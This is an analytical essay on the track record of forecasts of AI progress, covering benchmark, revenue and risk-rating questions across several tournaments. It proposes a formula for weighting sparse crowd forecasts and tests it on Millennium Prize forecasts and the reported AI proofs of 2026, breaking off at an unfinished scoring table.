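In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. The questions had horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and Javier Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction on each as it stood when the question closed.

Prieto used a version of the log score in which higher is better and an even spread of probability over the allowed range scores 0. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved date and quantity questions on the site. About 70% of them scored above 0, and the rest did no better than an even spread. Prieto suggests that these questions were harder than most, or that they attracted less effort despite the prizes.

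To look for bias, Prieto checked where the true value fell within each forecast's distribution. If forecasts aren't biased, the truth should land in the lowest tenth as often as in any other tenth. Across all 69 questions it did, as far as the data could show. But the questions covered four kinds of measure, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the total:

- Scores on AI benchmarks rose faster than forecasters expected.
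- Computing hardware and the number of research papers grew more slowly than they expected.
- Economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, also fell slightly short, but by no more than luck could explain.

Prieto was cautious about what the misses on hardware and papers mean for AI. Some hardware questions were about a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on a field's growth. So forecasters may have been right that AI would advance but wrong about these measures of it. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

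Forecasters who were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic. When the true value fell below the median forecast, it was more likely to be in the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median. Prieto thought none of the biggest surprises were near misses.

Accuracy had no relation to crowd size, which ranged from 25 to 100 people. This fits the evidence that a crowd gains little after its first few dozen members, but it can't show how accurate a crowd of ten would be. Accuracy also had no clear relation to horizon, although Prieto could compare only questions that resolved within a year of closing with those that took about two. The 95% interval for the effect of horizon was −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, which seems likely, the score could have fallen by up to 0.7 for each extra year, as much as the whole average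 score. The result is too imprecise to show that horizon doesn't matter.

A smaller tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of leading Metaculus users and AI safety experts, went better. On the 11 date and quantity questions that had resolved, the forecasters' average log score was 1.77. Their forecasts had no detectable bias, and on 23 yes/no questions they seemed underconfident, if anything. The best-fitting correction would have roughly doubled their log-odds, but the uncertainty range included no correction. Because the two tournaments asked different questions, the difference in scores may be a poor measure of the forecasters' relative skill.

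### What forecasters expected in 2022

The XPT, a tournament on threats to humanity's survival, collected forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of its near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 in all. Four of the resolved questions were about AI achievements that surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

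| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

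The experts came closer on every row, but how strongly this suggests that they understood AI better depends on how related the four outcomes were. If the outcomes were unrelated, the probability each group gave to all four happening would be the product of its separate probabilities, about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. That is a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the outcomes were closely related, because better language models raised several of the scores at once. If the four amounted to one surprise, the ratio would be only about 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four separate ratios. A reader who was undecided between the two groups' views of AI would then have reason to lean towards the experts, but not to dismiss the superforecasters.

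Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts were much too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year were 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Making every technology forecast more optimistic because forecasters had underestimated AI progress would have made these two forecasts less accurate.

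Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, which is a large gain. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

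The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot. Extending the trend is a stronger baseline there. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The institute announced parity in July 2026, which falls just short of overtaking, but their timing was about right.

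Short-run accuracy in the XPT also didn't show whose views on long-run risk to trust, although its organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100, including those caused by AI, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One explanation is that the two kinds of forecast require different skills. Another is that, with 38 questions, luck affects the ranking enough to hide a weak link. Either way, a reader can't use the early XPT scores to choose between a superforecaster and an expert who disagree about the end of the century.

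### Forecasts made a year ahead for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey asking people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the median forecasts with the results in its post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The 421 respondents came mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so as a group they expected fast progress.

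The last column of the table shows the actual gain on each benchmark as a percentage of the gain the median respondent expected. A figure above 100% means progress was faster than forecast.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
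| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. This is much better than the XPT's result, but the respondents had a much easier task because they were forecasting one year ahead rather than two or three, and ChatGPT had already shown what language models could do.

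Epoch AI identified two likely reasons for the miss on Cybench, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some relied on a sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. The second reason concerns disclosure rather than AI capability, and it matters for any milestone that depends on someone reporting a result.

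The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of lucky timing. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result. The median afterward was around 10% too high, as respondents overreacted slightly to the news.

Some of the results are also less certain than they look, so a forecaster can be wrong by several points without having misjudged AI progress. Epoch AI measured o3 at 18.7% on FrontierMath, well below OpenAI's figure, and the starting and final scores came from different testers. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and one company's model, and a rival model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

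### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same respondents were less accurate about the effects of AI outside the laboratory, and they erred in both directions. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

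An outdated starting figure caused part of the revenue miss. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which from the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion and removed roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, since revenue multiplied by about 4.8 in one year. Checking the starting figure takes a few minutes and would have helped more here than almost any improvement in judgment.

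Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in four areas. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and all three ratings rose. The Brier score for these three forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to mean much. The fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

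On the third of these, many respondents reasoned that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. But a model could also meet OpenAI's criteria by giving useful help to someone with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen. They seem to have overlooked this easier route.

Respondents could also give an 80% range for each number, which should contain the true value about 80% of the time. Their ranges did so 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The rate was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. The ranges were roughly the right width for benchmarks but too narrow for revenue, where respondents were confident in a trend that broke.

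### What a good year of benchmark forecasts says about AGI

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks, which would "naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI found that the later group did slightly better on the benchmarks, but the difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.39).

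If people who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2045 forecast next year's benchmark scores equally well, readers can't use those scores to determine which group is right. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still expect AGI to be decades away, because they think the benchmarks measure it poorly. RE-Bench, for example, gives a model clean tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves huge codebases and many things happening at once.

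Staff at the AI Futures Project, whose members have published some of the best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress, also took part. Three of those who let the organisers publish their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench and on public concern. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. This is a good result for people whom critics accuse of exaggeration. However, it covers only one year and about ten questions, which the organisers wrote around their own picture of how AI will develop.

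The 2026 survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion, and how much AI helps its users. It closed on 25 January 2026, and its forecasts can be checked at the end of the year.

### LEAP's first forecasts to meet events

LEAP's panel is large and chosen for its expertise, but its forecasts on two benchmarks soon proved too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

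The miss is smaller than it sounds because the hard set had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The 14% forecast therefore meant solving about two problems and the 33% forecast meant solving five, a jump that a single new model can make. The superforecasters also disagreed widely around the median, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

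In the second case, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The measurements come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. The record on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median, and most of the progress that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year had happened in 18 days.

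The experts' short-term and long-term forecasts also fit together badly. They expected the record to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies that it doubles about every seven months and would reach eight hours in about September 2027. Yet their median date for eight-hour tasks, in the same survey, was 2030. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 is much closer to what their own short-term forecast implies. The experts may have had a reason to expect a slowdown, or they may have answered each question without looking at the other. Readers can check other distant dates for measurable abilities the same way, by extending the forecasters' own short-term numbers.

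In both cases, hundreds of people answered, and they shared a mistake about the speed of progress. Asking more people like them would not have corrected it.

### Which way the errors run

The table sorts the results by what people were forecasting. The tournament in it is the one that Open Philanthropy commissioned.

| What people forecast | Too slow or too low | Too fast or too high |
|---|---|---|
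| Benchmarks and contests | The tournament's benchmarks, all four XPT outcomes, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro | SWE-bench Verified |
| Money | Revenue of three AI companies | The tournament's economic indicators, slightly |
| Research output and hardware | | Number of papers, computing hardware |
| Public concern about AI | | Share naming technology as the main problem |
| Danger from models | OpenAI's rating for chemical and biological threats | |

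The errors are most consistent in the benchmark row, where forecasts from 2019 to 2026 by open crowds, superforecasters and specialists nearly always underestimated progress. The error was largest among the XPT's superforecasters and close to zero among the enthusiasts who answered the AI Digest survey. So the size of any correction should depend on who made the forecast. Raising a benchmark forecast from a general panel is reasonable, but there is much less support for raising one from people who already expect rapid progress.

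Benchmark results support the common view that AI's abilities grow faster than forecasters expect, but the evidence is mixed on whether its effects on the world grow more slowly than expected. Paper counts and public concern did, but a group of optimists underestimated revenue, the most direct measure of whether people are using AI, by almost half. Public concern also doesn't measure adoption, because people can use a technology every day without calling it their country's most important problem.

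On yes/no questions about events, forecasters seem to have erred in the other direction, expecting too much progress. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy cites, found weak and inconclusive evidence of this. The study of about a million questions on four platforms found good calibration overall. But Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University study*, reports that the platforms in that study overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated them in elections. An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, found good calibration even at an early stage, when forecasters had little information.

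Forecasters usually predict benchmark results too late and events such as product launches, laws and public announcements too early. Both patterns can hold at once because a benchmark score rises whenever any developer builds a better model, and dozens are trying, whereas an event needs particular people to act before a deadline. A milestone question often combines the two. The "weakly general AI" question on Metaculus requires abilities that may come sooner than forecasters expect, but it also requires someone willing to train one system on an old Atari game and test it. The usual errors on these two parts run in opposite directions, so the record doesn't show whether forecasts for the whole question are likely to be too early or too late.

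### Why early results exaggerate the surprise

Milestones that arrive early get noticed first, which makes forecasters look too slow even when they aren't. Suppose a crowd makes 30 perfectly calibrated forecasts, each giving a different event an even chance of happening within five years. At a constant rate, each event has a 13% chance per year, so about four will happen in the first year, all ahead of their median dates. No event can be late until five years have passed, so anyone who looks only at the questions resolved at that point will find that the crowd's dates were too late every time.

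When a question can resolve as soon as something happens, as with the LEAP examples and the olympiad gold medal, a forecast can be proved too low before the deadline but can't be proved too high until then. For example, the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2030 could be proved too low as early as 2025. The institute also chose which results to highlight in its posts, and forecasts that are on course are less newsworthy.

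Questions with a fixed date avoid the problem, because they resolve at the same time whether progress was fast or slow. The tournament's benchmark questions and the AI Digest survey used fixed dates, so they are better evidence of whether forecasts run too fast or too slow. Their errors are also smaller than those in the most striking examples.

### How few independent tests there are

Counting questions makes the record look larger than it is, because Metaculus's 152 AI questions overlap with the 69 from Open Philanthropy's tournament. The XPT contributes four outcomes, the AI Digest survey ten that resolved, and LEAP two.

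Many of these outcomes move together. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with those on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because they all depend on one underlying ability. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. If the surprises on the five benchmarks correlate at 0.5, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent tests. At the same correlation, the XPT's four outcomes count as 1.6. Both sets also cover nearly the same period, in which companies rapidly increased spending on the same general method. If that method had stalled in 2023, the same forecasters would have missed most of these questions in the opposite direction.

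The record amounts to roughly a handful of independent surprises about how fast language models improve, most of them since 2020. These are enough reason to doubt a panel that expects benchmark progress to slow without explaining why, but they can't be used to estimate how many years to take off an AGI forecast, because no question in the record has a ten-year horizon or concerns an outcome like AGI.

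The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. It includes US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who work or look for work, and the share of US output from software and information services. Those results will be the first in the tournament to show whether people who forecast well two or three years ahead also forecast well eight years ahead.

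## Set the weight, with the Millennium Prize forecasts as a test

When a reader averages a forecast with their own estimate, the forecast's strengths and faults determine its weight, w. A short formula gives w from guesses about how large the errors are in the forecast and in the reader's estimate. Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, offer a way to test the formula. Many of these forecasts were sparse, and AI systems, or people working with them, have settled two of the problems since September 2026.

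### The formula

Suppose a reader's own estimate has an error variance of τ² in log-odds and the forecast has an error variance of v. Error here means the distance from the probability that someone with all the evidence available at the time would give. (It can't be measured from the outcome, because 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds.) If the two errors are uncorrelated, an average that gives the forecast a weight of w has an error variance of (1−w)²τ² + w²v, which is smallest when w = τ²/(τ² + v).

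The forecast's variance has two parts: s², from the error that all the forecasters share, and σ²/n, which is what remains of each person's individual error variance σ² after averaging over n people. The weight is therefore:

w = τ² / (τ² + s² + σ²/n)

This is the same split as in the formula for correlated forecasters, where ρ = s²/(s² + σ²).

The table uses τ² = 2.25 and σ² = 2. The first means a reader's own estimate is typically off by 1.5 in log-odds, so someone who says 10% could easily have said 2% or 33%. Both values are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for AI milestones.

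| Forecasters | s² = 0.5 | s² = 1 | s² = 2 | s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 17 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

When shared error is small, going from five forecasters to 200 raises the weight from 0.71 to 0.82. When it is large (s² = 2), going from 17 to 200 raises the weight by only 0.01. A forecast from five people on a clear question deserves more weight than one from 200 people on an unclear question.

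Suppose the reader estimates 10% and the forecast is 40%. If s² is 0.5, the reader should move to 29% with five forecasters and 32% with 200. If s² is 2, the reader should move to 22% with either 17 or 200 forecasters.

Vague wording and a long horizon both raise s², so they usually lower a forecast's weight more than a small crowd does. Vague wording lowers it more than a long horizon, because readers know which event they care about and the wording adds error only to the forecast. A long horizon also makes the reader's own estimate worse. Suppose the horizon adds 1.5 to both τ² and s², starting from 2.25 and 0.5. The weight for 17 forecasters then falls from 0.78 to 0.64, whereas it would fall to 0.52 if only s² rose.

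### How to guess s²

A reasonable starting weight is 0.5 for a clearly worded question that resolves within a year and has recent forecasts. The reader can then add to it.

- **Wording.** If the question has two plausible readings, estimate the probability under each, take half the gap in log-odds and square it. For readings that would give 10% and 30%, the gap is 1.35, so the amount to add is about 0.46.
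- **Rival views of AI.** Compare two groups' forecasts of the same event and take half the squared gap. The XPT groups' 1% and 9% for Nick Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030 are 2.3 apart in log-odds, which gives about 2.6. The comparison misses any mistake that both groups make, so it tends to be too low.
- **Age.** If a busier question about a similar ability has moved since the forecasters last looked, shift the old forecast by about the same amount. If the two questions are only loosely related, add the square of the movement instead.

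Copied forecasts call for a smaller n, not a larger s².

The individual part, σ², can be estimated from the spread of the forecasts. The five forecasts in the pooling example (1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%) have a variance of 2.6 in log-odds. An error in σ² matters little with ten or more forecasters.

These guesses are crude, but they don't need to be precise. With 17 forecasters, mistaking an s² of 1 for 2 changes w by 0.15. In the example of 10% and 40%, that moves the answer from 27% to 22%.

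### When both estimates use the same evidence

The formula assumes that the reader's errors and the crowd's are unrelated. That fails if both have read the same company announcements. If the two errors have a correlation of r, the best weight is:

w = (τ² − c) / (τ² + v − 2c), where c = r√(τ²v)

Shared evidence moves the weight towards whichever estimate is more accurate. With r = 0.5, the weight for five forecasters on a clear question (v = 0.9) rises from 0.71 to 0.89. For 17 forecasters on a very murky question (v = 4.1), it falls from 0.35 to 0.22. If the two estimates are about equally accurate, the weight hardly changes, but averaging them helps much less. With s² = 2 and 17 forecasters, the error variance of the combined estimate is 1.6 when r = 0.5 and 1.1 when the errors are unrelated. A reader who ignores the shared evidence will be too sure of the result.

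The overlap is worst when the reader's own estimate already reflects the forecast. Someone who started at 10%, moved to 20% after seeing the crowd's 40% in a newspaper, and now averages 20% with 40% has counted the crowd's forecast twice. Readers can avoid this by writing down an estimate before they see the forecast, or by reconstructing what it would have been.

### Bias, information and noise

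The BIN model, published by Satopää and colleagues in 2021, offers another explanation of these errors, in terms of bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent lean towards higher or lower probabilities. Information is how closely a forecast follows evidence relevant to the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the US intelligence tournaments that identified the superforecasters. They found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters each improved forecasts partly by reducing noise.

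A larger crowd mostly removes noise, so noise belongs mainly in σ². Bias that everyone shares and evidence that nobody in the crowd has seen both go into s². A reader who knows the direction of a bias should correct for it before choosing a weight. General panels, for example, have tended to forecast benchmark scores too low. If the direction is unknown, the square of the bias goes into s², so a typical bias of 0.7 in log-odds adds about 0.5.

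### What forecasters said about the Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The table shows the main forecasts from the second half of 2025.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the next problem (Metaculus) | 230 | 38% |
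| Someone solves the next problem (Metaculus) | 61 | September 2031 (October 2028 to February 2036) |
| An AI operating independently solves one, with the proof in a journal (Metaculus) | 20 | June 2035 (before 2030 to March 2044) |
| Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis (Metaculus) | 21 | December 2059 |
| AI solves one before 2030 (Manifold) | 173 traders | 31% |
| AI solves one or gives substantial help by 2030 (LEAP) | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters in the survey | 20% from each group |
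| The same by 2040 (LEAP experts) | 277 in the survey | 60% |

The 38% comes from isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which has no year in its title. It is the forecast probability that AI solves the next problem, whenever that happens, so it is compatible with a solution in 2027 or in 2060.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had the strictest rules of the questions, and it shows how much a few people can move a forecast. In January 2025, its 14 forecasters gave a 39% chance of a solution before 2030. By July, two more people had joined and the chance had fallen to 28%. In August, with 18 forecasters, it was 27%, so the crowd had become more sceptical in the year before the breakthroughs.

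In July 2025, Manifold had two almost identical markets on when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had 53 traders and a 31% chance for 2025 to 2029. The other had 46 traders and a 55% chance for the same years. By the half-squared-gap rule, these two probabilities alone imply an error variance of about 0.5 for each market.

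The Metaculus forecasts are also hard to reconcile. They gave a 25% chance that someone would solve the next problem by October 2028 and a 50% chance by September 2031, which implies about a 37% chance before 2030. They also gave a 27% chance that AI would independently solve one before 2030, so AI would account for nearly three-quarters of the solutions before then. But the chance that AI would solve the next problem, whenever that happened, was only 38%, so AI would account for only about a sixth of later solutions. Hardly anyone believes that AI will get worse at mathematics relative to people, so it is more likely that different people answered the three questions or that they had different ideas of what "solved" means.

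Forecasts for the very near future did better. In January 2025, 75 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* put the chance of success before July 2025 at 0.8%. No AI system solved one in that time, and a similar Manifold market resolved No.

### One superforecaster's reasons

Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. Mayland gave AI a 2% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2030 forecast was about twice the panel's median.

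The 2% came from the question's rules for resolution. Mayland explains that LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute declares it solved. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. An award in 2027 would therefore have needed publication by the end of 2025. For the Poincaré conjecture, the gap between publication and the institute's announcement was seven years.

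A statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast for 2030 the most. In early 2025, Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and gave the statement a lot of weight. He thought other panelists might not have seen it, or might have lowered their forecasts because of Clay's rules.

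A reader who saw only the panel's 20% couldn't tell these explanations apart. If a panelist thought there was an even chance that Clay would recognise a solution in time, an answer of 20% would mean they saw a 40% chance that AI produces one early enough. A reader can therefore learn more from one well-explained forecast than from the median of several hundred.

The panel also disagreed widely. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 30% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave more than 81%. If the answers follow a bell curve in log-odds, their variance is about 2.9, not far from the σ² of 2 in the formula's example.

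### An estimate from November 2025

Suppose a reader in November 2025 wanted to estimate the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2029. One solution in 25 years is a yearly rate of 4%, which gives about a 15% chance of another solution over four years. If there is a 38% chance that the next solution comes from AI, the estimate is about 6%.

Mayland objected to the base rate because the problems are much older than the prizes. He estimated that they had been open for about 100 years on average, and mathematicians had solved one of them. That is one success in about 700 problem-years, or a 3% chance of a solution over four years with six problems left. A trader on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* counted 500 problem-years, which gives 5%. After multiplying by AI's 38% share, the prior is 6% with the original base rate, 2%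 with the trader's and 1% with Mayland's, so the choice of base rate alone changes the prior about fourfold.

The sparse forecast was 27%, from about 20 people, with strict rules and a four-year horizon. A reader might have started with an s² of 0.5, then added 0.5 for the gap between the twin Manifold markets and 1 for the wording and rival views of AI. With s² = 2 and 20 forecasters, the formula gives w = 0.52. Rounding w to 0.5 and averaging 6% with 27% in log-odds gives about 13%.

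Two parts of this calculation were wrong, and the reader could have noticed both without knowing the future. The first is how it treats AI's share. Taking 38% of the historical rate assumes that AI will only find solutions that people would have found anyway, so the total rate stays the same. If people continue at 4% a year and AI adds its own chance, a 38% share implies an extra rate of about 2.5% a year, or 9% over four years.

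The other mistake is overlooking that the 27% refers to a narrower event than the one the reader cares about. AI could solve a problem with human help, or so late in 2029 that no journal could print the proof in time. If the reader gives one of these outcomes a 15% chance when the narrower event doesn't happen, the forecast for the reader's event is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.15 = 38%. Averaging 9% with 38% gives about 20%.

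### What happened in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. A second AI model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

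The mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University followed on 20 November with a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge announced that, with Anthropic's model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

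The speed surprised insiders too. OpenAI had started its model on all six open problems only on 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). So better judgment probably would not have prevented part of the forecasters' miss.

### Which questions the proofs satisfy

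An AI solution to a Millennium problem now exists, but several of the forecasting questions require more than that. Three of these additional requirements cause most of the difficulty.

**Independence.** OpenAI says its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. Staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a related success, showed them that result, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups, but OpenAI says all the ideas came from the agents. This would satisfy Manifold's rules, which let people set up the system but not add logical steps or insights. An administrator who took "operating independently" to rule out any steering could still resolve the question No.

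The background complicates this, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related equations with an outside force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI turned to this method after hearing about their work. OpenAI says rumours prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

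The Riemann proof is a weaker example of AI independence. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof would probably not qualify under a rule that forbids human insights.

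The Metaculus question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Manifold's market on the year requires either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that Clay officially accepts, and it resolves to the year the paper first became public, even as a preprint. If a journal accepted OpenAI's proof in 2028, the market would therefore resolve to 2026. The market can't resolve until either requirement is met, although the paper that decides it may already be public.

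OpenAI's agents established the two of Clay's four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that amount to a disproof, and both allow an outside force on the fluid. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem, so some might call the solution a loophole. The November result by Alpöge and Buckmaster answers this objection, because their fluid breaks down with no outside force, as mathematician Terence Tao's blog described it that month. But the two mathematicians led that work with heavy help from AI, so it is harder to credit to an independent system than the OpenAI proof.

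The rules therefore give different answers to what sounds like one question.

| Question | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, independent AI | Yes after journal publication, if steering is allowed | Probably not |
| Manifold, year of an AI solution | Probably 2025–2029, after publication or acceptance by Clay | Probably doesn't count |
| LEAP, AI solves or substantially helps | Yes, if Clay recognises it in time | Yes, if Clay recognises it in time |
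| Prize market on Solflare | No, because it is a disproof | Yes, once Clay awards the prize |

The last row refers to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a market whose rules accept only a positive proof. In June 2026 its prices implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Under Clay's two-year rule, an award by then would have required a solution published before 2026, and mathematicians had accepted no such solution. Someone who had read the rules could have put the chance close to zero. The cost of tying up money until 2028 explains only part of that price.

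The Clay Mathematics Institute defends its slow process, while noting that it wrote the rules when computer checking of proofs was much less developed. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to change or interpret them. Clay's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance and said that human understanding of it would take arduous work. If publication comes in 2027, recognition can't come before 2029, and it would come in 2034 if the gap between the two were as long as it was for the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's question for 2030 is now mostly a forecast of how quickly Clay will act.

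In late November, MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* listed the Riemann hypothesis as "solved" in its column for mathematical status but "active" in its column for status at Clay.

Some questions didn't cover the event because they named the wrong solver. In March 2026, a Manifold market with 21 traders gave a 13% chance that a particular Google DeepMind team would publish a Navier–Stokes solution by 2027. Taking 13% as the chance that AI would solve the problem would have ignored every other company.

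### Scoring the estimates

The table gives each estimate's Brier score in two cases. In the first, the event is that AI produces a correct solution in time, which has happened. In the second, the question resolves No because its extra requirements aren't met.

| Estimate | Probability | Score if Yes | Score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
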